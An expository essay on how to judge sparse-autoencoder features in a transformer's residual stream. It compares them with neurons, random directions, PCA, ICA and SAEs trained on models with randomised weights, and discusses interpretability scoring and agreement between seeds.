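# Baselines for judging dictionary features in the transformer residual stream

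## Why residual stream features cannot be scored against neurons

In language model research, dictionary learning means rewriting a model's internal activations, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers, as sums of a few directions taken from a large stock called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches something a person can describe in words, such as court cases or the letter W, so many assessments of a dictionary rest on how well short descriptions fit its directions. An arbitrary set of directions might score just as well, so researchers need a baseline for comparison. Individual neurons serve as the baseline in one part of a language model, but the residual stream, where much of the work on dictionaries takes place, has no such natural unit.

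### The stream and its axes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a starting vector of d numbers for each one. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that appears often in this literature, d is 512. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks read the current vectors and add their outputs to them. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns this vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

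An MLP computes

F(x) = B σ(A x).

The matrix A multiplies the stream vector x, the function σ acts on each entry of the result separately, and the matrix B writes the output back to the stream. In the simplest case σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number that σ produces is the output of one unit, called a neuron.

Suppose somebody rotates the stream, so that every vector x becomes Rx, where R is an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles, so that RᵀR is the identity). Left at that, the change would wreck the model. But replace A with ARᵀ and B with RB, and the MLP computes

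R B σ(A Rᵀ R x) = R B σ(A x) = R F(x),

which is the old output, rotated. Adding it to the stream gives Rx + RF(x) = R(x + F(x)), so the next block again receives the old vector in rotated form. Attention blocks also begin and end with matrices, and the same replacement works for them. Once R has gone into the starting vectors and Rᵀ into the final matrix, the rotated transformer produces the same output as the original on every input, although the coordinates of its stream are different.

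Normalisation complicates this, because transformers rescale the stream before a block reads it. The variant called RMSNorm is harmless, since it divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation does not change. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the d coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean distinguishes the all-ones direction from every other. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) moved the mean subtraction, which is linear, into the matrices that write to the stream, and the scales into the matrices that read from it. This leaves only RMSNorm between the blocks, and they proved that any orthogonal R leaves the function of such a network unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this theorem to compress language models,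 rotating them for arithmetic with four-bit numbers.

We cannot rotate the neurons in the same way. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs anticlockwise by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In general, no adjustment of A and B can correct this, because the nonlinearity sits between them. An elementwise function such as σ therefore gives the MLP a privileged basis, meaning a set of coordinate axes that the network's operations single out.

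A privileged basis makes neurons a fair baseline for a dictionary, although it does not guarantee that its axes mean anything, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used neurons as a baseline in a one-layer model. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates cannot serve the same purpose. If the stream is rotated and the weights are adjusted to match, the new model behaves identically, but each coordinate of the original can correspond to a mixture of all the new coordinates. Scores for the coordinates could therefore differ between the two models, so they cannot measure anything about the function that both models compute.

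### Axis alignment in trained models

The rotation argument concerns what the architecture permits, but training can still favour some axes over others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that training does favour some axes. They started from Tim Dettmers's observation that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, each would contribute about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, and no coordinate should stand out so far. In a 200-million-parameter model with d = 1280, they counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and found 20 to 60 in a typical layer.

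Kurtosis measures how heavy-tailed the activations are without requiring a threshold. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution and is higher for heavier tails. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of their sum resemble Gaussian draws, so the kurtosis should be close to 3. The residual streams of trained models had values far above that, and randomly rotating the same activations brought them to almost exactly 3. High kurtosis indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that a basis is unprivileged.

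They then tested possible causes. A model with a single-scale RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm performed as well, and its tails were if anything heavier. They also considered rounding error, but rotating the trained model changed its test loss much less than changing the random seed does. Finally, they trained two models with fixed random rotations at every point where a block reads from or writes to the stream. In the first, all blocks shared one rotation. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, and the heavy tails appeared in the basis in which the blocks compute. The second used a different rotation for each read and write, which left only small tails. Both models learned essentially as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need the alignment.

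That left the optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam, the usual choice, scales the update to each weight by a running average of that weight's squared gradients, and this elementwise step depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues named it as the cause only tentatively. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, later trained GPT-2 models with different optimisers and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also rescales each weight separately) and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not. Their SGD model also predicted text worst, so the outliers might have come from better training rather than from Adam itself. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ruled this out at small scale. They trained a 12-million-parameter model with SGD for about 16 times as many steps, until it matched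 the loss of the Adam version. Its kurtosis stayed near the Gaussian value, while the Adam version's was more than 100 higher.

It is less clear whether the outlying axes mean anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are artefacts, because the same coordinates stand out whatever the input, while Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that dictionary features align with them. Either way, the outliers are at most about 5% of the axes in the model that Elhage and colleagues measured. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) scored the residual axes and found that they did no better than random directions. The axes are best treated as one more arbitrary baseline, though Adam has affected some of them.

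### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

A feature is a direction that a model is thought to use to represent something. A model may represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, works if few features are active at once, because directions that are not quite orthogonal then rarely interfere. With superposition, a set of axes with one per dimension is too small to include every feature, so dictionaries have more entries than the stream has dimensions.

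The usual way to learn one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds each activation vector from a few active units out of many:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Each hidden unit is a latent. Its row of E, the encoder vector, determines together with a bias when the latent is active, and its column of D, the decoder vector, is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

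‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|fᵢ|,

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with α setting the balance. Cunningham and colleagues used the same vectors for encoding and decoding and fixed their length at 1; otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each token. The expansion factor, the number of latents divided by d, ranges from 2 in the main comparison by Cunningham and colleagues to 64 in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025).

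An SAE avoids the problem with the axes. If we rotate the stream by R, replace the encoder E with ERᵀ and the decoder D with RD, and rotate c too, the latent activations and the loss stay the same. But the loss doesn't measure meaning or what later layers do with x, so a latent is an estimate of a feature and can be wrong.

L0 and explained variance measure the fit. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x and x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Neither measure tests whether people can describe what the latents represent. For example, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, reaches an explained variance of 1 if it keeps all its components, whether or not anyone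 can describe them.

For readability, researchers use auto-interpretability scores. One language model receives passages on which a latent is active and writes a description; a language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text. Three versions matter here:

- In simulation, from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the scorer predicts the strength of activation at every token. The score is the correlation with the true activations, so 0 is chance.
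- In detection, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the latent.
- In fuzzing, from the same work, passages arrive with some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks fall on tokens that activate the latent.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing as the area under a classification curve, for which 0.5 is chance. The procedures reward different qualities in a description. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case but also admits many false ones, while "stop after don't" is accurate but misses half the pattern. Detection doesn't require the scorer to find the right token. Fuzzing depends less on context, and Paulo and colleagues note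 that a description naming only a common token can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. All three procedures test whether a description predicts the latent's activity, but not whether the model uses the latent.

The scores are also noisy. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the describing model and the wording of the description. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the choice of SAE architecture for less than 7%. Averages were more stable than scores for individual latents. The mean detection score on that model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, while the top-scoring latents changed from draw to draw. A baseline is therefore most informative when the same pipeline scores both it and the SAE, and a gap between averages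 is more reliable than a ranking of individual latents.

Sparse probing starts with a label instead of a description. People sort texts by some concept, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The researcher then picks the one or few latents that best separate the groups and measures how well those latents predict the label. Success shows that a few latents are enough to recover the information, which is weaker than showing that the model computed it.

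Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) compares two sets of directions, P and Q. For each direction in P it takes the cosine with the closest match in Q, and then averages:

MMCS(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σₚ max_q cos(p, q).

Mean max cosine similarity is useful where the true features are known, as in synthetic data, or for comparing two dictionaries. Swapping the two sets of vectors being compared can change the score. The chance level is above zero because, among many random directions, one will happen to lie fairly close to a given vector. With 32,768 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match has an expected cosine of a little under 0.2.

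### Null models and the sources of a readable latent

Comparing a description's score with a chance level such as 0.5 shows only whether the description beats guessing. A stricter test uses a null model, a comparison system that lacks the thing under test but otherwise resembles the real system. The researcher runs the whole analysis on both systems.

In interpretability, the idea owes much to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image matter to a classifier's output. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the top layer down or in a single layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when none of the learned weights remained. They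 resembled the output of an edge detector, which can outline a bird without a model or training data. A map that barely changes when the weights are randomised cannot help anyone debug what the model learned, however sensible it looks.

Whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that passes on one kind of data can fail on another because the input leaves little room for its output to differ.

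Méloux and colleagues (2025) generalise the test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A "dead salmon" is their term for an analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. An ordinary statistical correction removes some of these cases. In the harder ones, the effect is large relative to chance but not relative to a randomised network. They recommend several nulls, including randomising all weights, resetting one block, rotating the representation at random and using partly trained checkpoints, because each removes something different. The choice of null matters for dictionaries. A random rotation can test a claim about the stream's axes, but an SAE retrained after the rotation has an equally good solution with identical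 latents, so that null would be uninformative for the SAE. They also consider beating a null a minimal requirement, since several incompatible explanations may all meet it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same image. In the SAE version of their test, researchers instead train a new SAE on a randomised transformer, whose weights carry no learned computation, and compare its average score with that of the SAE from the trained model. Equal averages show that the score is insensitive to the transformer's training, but they do not show that the two dictionaries contain the same latents, or that the dictionary from the trained model missed what the model learned.

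Heap and colleagues argue that readable latents can reflect the statistics of the text or the architecture, as well as learned computation. Adding the tools of measurement gives five possible sources:

- The text: some words and topics are rare and distinctive, so a latent that follows a single token is easy to describe.
- The architecture: even with random weights, a transformer may pass on the sparse structure of its input.
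- The model's training, which is the source that most researchers want to study.
- The dictionary method: an SAE searches a large space for directions that are seldom active, and rarely active directions may be easier to describe.
- The scorer: its prompts, its sampled passages and its tolerance for vague descriptions all affect the result.

Each baseline removes or weakens some of these and leaves the others in place.

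| Baseline | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in a trained stream | the dictionary method | text, architecture, training, scorer |
| PCA | the search for sparse latents | text, architecture, training, scorer, some fitting to the data |
| SAE on a randomised transformer | the model's training | text, architecture, dictionary method, scorer |
| SAE with its encoder or decoder vectors held near random values | part of the dictionary method | text, architecture, training, scorer |

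The experiments are less clear-cut than the entries. For example, a randomised transformer that keeps its trained token embeddings retains some of what the model learned in training. The differences between scores also do not measure how much each factor contributes. If an SAE scores 0.85 on a trained model and 0.80 on a randomised one, that does not mean training contributed only 0.05 of the readability, because the trained model's latents may describe different and more complicated things equally well.

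## A one-layer model: features compared with neurons and with randomised weights

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran both the neuron comparison and a randomised-weight control on one very small model. Their transformer has one attention block and one MLP, with 128 dimensions in the residual stream and 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and then trained SAEs on the neurons' outputs. The neurons and the dictionary therefore describe the same 512 numbers, which makes them easy to compare.

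The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, which the team calls features, and most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096. Of its latents, 168 were never active on a sample of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. The team excluded both groups, leaving 3,636. This raises the dictionary's average interpretability slightly, because almost none of the rarest latents were interpretable.

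### Rating latents and neurons

The team trusted human judgement more than any metric, so one of its members, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. For each unit he formed an interpretation and scored it out of 14: up to 3 points for his confidence in it, up to 5 for how well it fitted the tokens on which the unit was most active, up to 3 for how well it fitted the tokens the unit makes more likely to come next, and up to 3 for how specific it was. An extra point could partly make up for a poor fit to the output tokens.

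Many neurons seem to respond to one thing if a researcher looks only at their strongest activations, so the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals, sampled from all of them and scored each interval separately. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it. The median interval from a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small and had one rater, who may have been able to tell latents from neurons because latents are active much more rarely, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points.

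To cover more units, the team used the simulation procedure of Bills and colleagues. For each unit, Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote an explanation from 49 examples. Ten of these showed the tokens that most strongly activated the unit in other contexts, so that the explanation could distinguish "the" in general from "the" in texts about machine learning. In a new session, Claude used the explanation to predict activations on 60 examples of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activations, and it was significantly higher for latents than for neurons.

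The size of that advantage depends on how the scorer weights the examples. The 60 examples contain far more activating text than an ordinary sample would. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted them to match real frequencies, many latents' scores fell to near zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. On random examples, an average of 88% of a latent's true activations are zero, against 54% for a neuron. After reweighting, an explanation can therefore score well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and a few false alarms greatly lower its score. The team reasonably saw this as a defect of the reweighting, but it means that the gap between latents and neurons partly results from the sampling.

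Another automated test checked whether explanations could predict effects on the model's output. In a one-layer model, neuron activations pass through only the MLP's output matrix, a normalisation step and the final matrix to produce the next-token scores. All of this is linear except for part of the normalisation, so multiplying a latent's decoder vector by these matrices shows approximately which tokens the latent makes more likely. Claude received the earlier explanation with 100 tokens, half strongly promoted by the latent and half random, and judged which ones could plausibly come next. Claude averaged 74% on latents and 58% on neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

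### Shuffling the weights

All of these tests keep the trained model fixed and change the units. A higher score for latents shows that dictionary learning has found more readable units than the neurons, but it does not show where those units came from. Suppose the tokens of a foreign script produce similar activations only because they tend to occur together in the text. An SAE could find this cluster and Claude could easily describe it, while the neurons would score badly because each mixes several clusters. The dictionary would score higher even if training the model had added nothing to what was already in the text.

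Bricken and colleagues addressed this by randomly shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in the trained transformer. Shuffling keeps the same numbers in each matrix, so any difference in the results must come from their arrangement. The team then trained a new SAE on the shuffled model's activations and repeated the human and automated tests.

Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active on parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but the team could not work out what those parts had in common. The scores compare as follows, with medians where there are numbers:

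| Test | Neurons | Latents, trained model | Latents, shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, out of 14 | 0 | 12 | lower than trained, with a cluster at 0 |
| Claude's prediction of activations | lowest | middle | highest |
| Claude's prediction of output tokens | 53% | 74% | 50% |

In the activation test, the shuffled model's dictionary had a higher median score than the trained model's because of its single-token latents. The team called a latent single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled model had more of these latents, and they were also purer, often responding to the same token even in their weakest interval. An explanation that names the token predicts nearly all of their activations, so they easily score well. Among the other latents, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled model's latents scored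 about as badly as neurons.

So the text, the architecture and the SAE can produce easily described latents even with an untrained transformer, but in this model they produced no readable latents for anything more complicated than a token. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. I put more weight on the comparison within the second group than on either median, since the medians mostly reflect how many single-token latents each dictionary contains.

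The rubric for the human ratings puts the shuffled model at a disadvantage. That model promotes arbitrary tokens, so no interpretation of its latents can earn the points for outputs, and its highest possible total falls from 14 to 11, below the trained model's median of 12. The rubric does not explain the cluster at 0, however, because a latent with a clear meaning would still have earned points for its activations. The 50% result in the output test also follows from the shuffling, as the team acknowledged, and would be the same whatever the latents responded to.

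The team's best argument that the trained model's latents are informative about the model nevertheless came from the latents' effects on outputs. An SAE is trained only on the activations, without access to the matrices that come after them. If a latent's effect on the output fits the text that activates it, the text alone cannot explain the match. One latent, for example, responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Its decoder vector raises the scores of Arabic characters, and removing the latent made the model worse at predicting them. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one such example.

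This shows that the model uses the information in that direction, but the direction might still not be a unit in the model's own computation. In the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant imagined a network that draws animals. Its early layers reduce each request to fifty quantities, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw using only those quantities. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably still find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". Activating the giraffe latent would presumably produce a giraffe, so it would pass an output test too. Another participant replied that sparse latents suit language models better than a single-task network, because language models perform a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. A randomised control cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can agree that training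 matters.

In the same discussion, Marks, Mueller and Bau describe a similar control on Pythia-70M, a model with several layers. They trained SAEs on its MLPs before and after randomising its weights. Most latents from the randomised model were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to particular tokens, such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else, the best latents responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". The researchers inspected the latents but did not score them, whereas *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported similar automated scores for trained and randomised multi-layer models.

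### Comparing the dictionaries themselves

One commenter in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* proposed comparing the dictionaries directly, using MMCS. The commenter reported an MMCS above .95 between two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random starting weights. For dictionaries from a trained model and a randomised one, the commenter recalled from memory an MMCS below about .3. The commenter did not specify the model, the layer or the size of the dictionaries.

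A cosine similarity near .3 can mean no resemblance. *research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal* found that the cosines of the closest matches between dictionaries clustered near .3 and near 1, and that the lower group looked just like random vectors. The chance level differs between set-ups, but the commenter's figure is compatible with two unrelated sets of directions.

We should expect unrelated directions even if the latents in both dictionaries represented exactly the same things. Shuffling the weights gives each token a new embedding and each neuron new inputs, so a latent for "man" in the shuffled model would point in a different direction from the one in the trained model, even if both were active on exactly the same tokens. We can therefore infer very little about what the latents represent from a low MMCS between the two models.

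Comparing activations avoids this problem. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different seed. For individual latents in the first transformer's dictionary, they looked for the latent in the second's dictionary whose activations correlated best over about 41 million tokens. The best match for the Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.91, and the best match for a DNA latent had 0.92. They took such matches as a sign that features exist in some sense beyond individual models. But both transformers learned from the same text, which could also explain the matches. The same comparison between a trained and a shuffled model would be more informative, because it could identify the latents that appear only after training.

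The commenter's other figure, .95, is an important reference point. If an SAE finds almost the same directions from any starting weights, a missing latent probably reflects a real difference between the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

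MMCS allows several latents to share one closest match, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They applied it separately to the encoder and decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%. Using closest matches instead of the one-to-one pairing gave almost the same fraction on Pythia, so the one-to-one requirement does not explain the disagreement.

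Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Shared latents had better detection scores on average, but many unshared ones were interpretable too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, although its cosine similarity with the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima, and conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

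Both sets of figures could be correct, because agreement between seeds depends on how the SAE is built and trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds, using smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with that kind of SAE than with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent activations. In their experiments, agreement fell with more latents or a higher k, and rose with longer training.

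Training time can greatly affect how similar the dictionaries from different seeds are. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared MMCS between seeds with the value for random dictionaries. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the SAE's reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while its directions still depend heavily on the seed.

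This makes it hard to test what training contributes by comparing dictionaries. If only 42% of latents reappear when the seed alone changes, a latent's absence from a randomised model's dictionary is weak evidence that it came from training, because it might also be absent from a second dictionary for the trained model. A fair comparison would train several SAEs on each model, match latents by their activations, and check whether dictionaries from the trained and randomised models differ more than dictionaries from two seeds on the same model. Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that the latents came from training, since an SAE might find the same single-token latents in a randomised model every time.

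### What carries over to the residual stream

The neuron comparison does not apply to the residual stream, because the stream has no privileged basis. Even in the one-layer model, the stream's 128 coordinates are not a meaningful alternative to the dictionary in the way the 512 neurons are.

The randomised-weight control also works in the residual stream. A researcher can shuffle the weights, train a new SAE on the stream and score it in the same way, without choosing any axes. The researcher can also separate single-token latents from the rest, which may be even more important in the stream because the token's embedding is one of the terms summed in the stream vector. An SAE can therefore pick up the token's identity without relying on anything the layers compute.

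The output test is harder to interpret in a deeper model. Nonlinear layers come between a latent and the next-token scores, so multiplying the decoder vector by the final matrix may miss much of what the latent does. Researchers can still remove a latent and measure how the predictions change. Low agreement between seeds may also be a problem in the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement there than in the MLPs for GPT-2 and SmolLM, another family of small models, but not for Pythia.

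## Comparing features with random directions, PCA and ICA

The residual stream has no neurons to serve as a baseline, so researchers have to choose other directions to compare with dictionary features. They can draw directions at random, use the stream's coordinate axes, or compute directions from the activations with PCA or independent component analysis (ICA). These comparisons can test whether a method that takes less compute than dictionary learning finds equally interpretable directions in the same activations. They can't show whether the model's training mattered, because they all use the same trained model.

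In 2013, researchers reported that the units in the last feature layer of an image classifier were no more meaningful than random combinations of those units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) came to the opposite conclusion for AlexNet, an early image classifier. It measured how well the image regions that activate a unit overlap with regions labeled with a concept. Single units matched the concepts better than random combinations did, and randomly rotating the activations significantly reduced interpretability. The earlier researchers had judged directions by looking at the images that activated them most, which may be too coarse a test to show the difference.

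*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found many neurons in BERT, an early transformer language model, that seemed to respond to one simple pattern, but the patterns did not hold across datasets. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron over four datasets. A high score on one dataset may therefore depend as much on the text as on the direction, whether the direction comes from an SAE or from a rival method.

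### The rival dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues made the main comparison for the residual stream in September 2023. They used Pythia-70M, which has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the stream at each layer. The dictionaries compare as follows:

| Directions | Where they come from | Number available | Active when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate axes | the entries of the stream vector | 512 | the entry is positive |
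| Random directions | random draws | no limit | the dot product with the stream vector is positive |
| PCA | greatest variance, each direction orthogonal to the others | at most 512 | the token is on the positive side |
| ICA | least Gaussian activations | at most 512 | the token is on the positive side |
| SAE | training for sparse reconstruction | 1,024 | the dot product exceeds a learned threshold |

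A latent's activation is never negative, but the dot product of a direction with the stream vector can be, so the team replaced negative values with zero for the axes and the random directions. They estimated PCA from as much data as they used for the SAE, but used only about 4 million activations for ICA because it converges more slowly.

ICA is the baseline most similar to an SAE. A direction that mixes many features should have roughly Gaussian activations, while one that isolates a rare feature should have activations near zero on most tokens and large on a few. ICA searches for directions of the second kind. PCA chooses directions only by variance, and a direction can have high variance without isolating a feature.

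The team scored directions with the simulation procedure of Bills and colleagues, using 64-token fragments from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. GPT-4 described each direction from five of the 20 fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then simulated the direction's activations on ten other fragments, five that strongly activated it and five random ones on which its activation varied. Each score is a single correlation over all ten fragments. The team scored 150 directions from each dictionary and gave 95% confidence intervals around the means.

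The first five latents in layer 1, whose order is arbitrary, illustrate the scoring scale. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and one about the number 5 and some personal names scored 0.57. A latent for parts of names scored 0.33 and one for legal terms 0.19. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means it predicted worse than chance. Latents can clearly outscore random directions, PCA and ICA on average even if many of their descriptions are poor.

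### The lead shrinks in later layers

The latents scored far higher than all four baselines in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they showed almost no improvement over the baselines. ICA was the best baseline overall, and the coordinate axes did no better than random directions.

SAEs may find worse directions in later layers, which would explain the decline. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the scoring procedure may be at fault. Later latents build on earlier ones, so they may follow more complicated patterns. Some may be easier to explain by the tokens they promote, which GPT-4 was not given. Language models of the time also did poorly on patterns that depended on the previous or next token. One latent in layer 5, the last layer, was active on tokens inside parentheses, and the output tokens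 it promoted most were all versions of the closing parenthesis. The layer therefore contains at least some meaningful latents, but one example is not enough to tell how much of the decline comes from the scorer. For the last layer, the scores alone give little reason to prefer an SAE to ICA.

Across layers and dictionary sizes, SAE latents with more skewed or heavier-tailed activations tended to have higher scores. These correlations were weak, at roughly 0.15 to 0.24, but the variance of the activations had almost no correlation with the score (0.02). This may help explain why PCA, which selects for variance, did worse than ICA.

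The team also compared individual units. One latent was active mostly on apostrophes, and its weaker activations fell on similar punctuation. Removing it from the stream mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as expected for words like "let's". To find a comparable coordinate axis, the team looked for axes with extreme values on an apostrophe in a test sentence. Several were the outlier axes that Elhage and colleagues had studied. The best of the others had many apostrophes among its strongest activations, but apostrophes accounted for very little of its middle and lower range. The outliers also affected the SAE, as the latent most active on that apostrophe mainly read from an outlier axis.

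### A misleading tie in the first runs

Preliminary runs in July 2023 had given a less favourable result. In layer 2 of the same model, the latents scored no higher on average than the coordinate axes, which scored well above random directions. These runs used between 40 and 150 directions per dictionary, with PCA estimated from about a million activations and ICA from about 65,000.

The tie came from the way the score combines two kinds of fragment. Some axes stay high throughout a passage, for example in text that is mostly numbers. A description such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" is then enough to distinguish strongly activating passages from random ones, even if it does not help predict which tokens within a passage have higher values.

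An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a direction's activation averages 6 on the strongly activating fragments and 1 on the random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each group. A scorer that predicts one constant for the first group and a lower constant for the second achieves a correlation of

√(2.5² / (2.5² + 2²)) ≈ 0.78,

although its correlation within each group is zero.

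When the team scored the two kinds of fragment separately, the latents scored higher than every alternative on both. Latents that reappeared almost unchanged in other dictionaries scored higher still, which suggested that the SAEs might need better training. The later dictionaries also had the highest combined scores in the early layers. The advantage of the axes over random directions in July did not hold up in the September comparison, so a result from one layer and one way of sampling fragments is evidently too fragile to show whether the axes are meaningful.

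### How much of the lead comes from sparsity

The baselines also differ from latents in how often they are active. With negative values set to zero, random directions are active on half of all tokens on average, although an individual direction may be active more or less often. The average is half because a direction w and its opposite, −w, are equally likely to be drawn, and if w is active on a fraction p of tokens, −w is active on the remaining 1 − p, ignoring exact zeros.

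A latent is active only when its dot product exceeds a threshold, because its bias was always negative in practice. If the dot products were Gaussian with mean zero, a threshold of two standard deviations would leave the latent active on about 2.3% of tokens, and a threshold of three on about 0.13%.

A latent's threshold might matter more than its direction. A short description can cover a rare event such as an apostrophe, but is unlikely to cover half the tokens in a corpus. The threshold also removes the weak activations that other features cause by interference. A latent could therefore score higher than a random direction because it has a threshold, even if its direction were no better.

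PCA is also limited because its components must be orthogonal. Suppose two features are equally common and equally strong, rarely occur together, and point 60 degrees apart. The first principal component points halfway between them and responds to both. No pair of orthogonal directions can match both features exactly, but an SAE can learn a separate direction for each.

Cunningham and colleagues ran three controls for these differences. In the simplest, they varied the dictionary size. SAEs with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions still scored highly, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The latents' advantage therefore did not depend on having more directions than PCA or ICA.

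Another control used only random fragments for scoring. The original mixture always included five fragments containing a latent's strongest activations, which may be easier to predict. With only random fragments, all scores fell substantially, but the latents still scored higher than the baselines, especially in the early layers. This control probably puts latents at a disadvantage because they are active on few tokens, so a small random sample contains little activity to predict.

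In the most direct control, the team equalised sparsity by keeping only the K largest PCA or ICA activations at each token and setting the rest to zero. They set K to the average number of active latents in an SAE with 512 latents, trained on the same layer. PCA also has 512 components, so the average component was then active as often as the average latent. Equalising sparsity removed at most a small fraction of the latents' lead.

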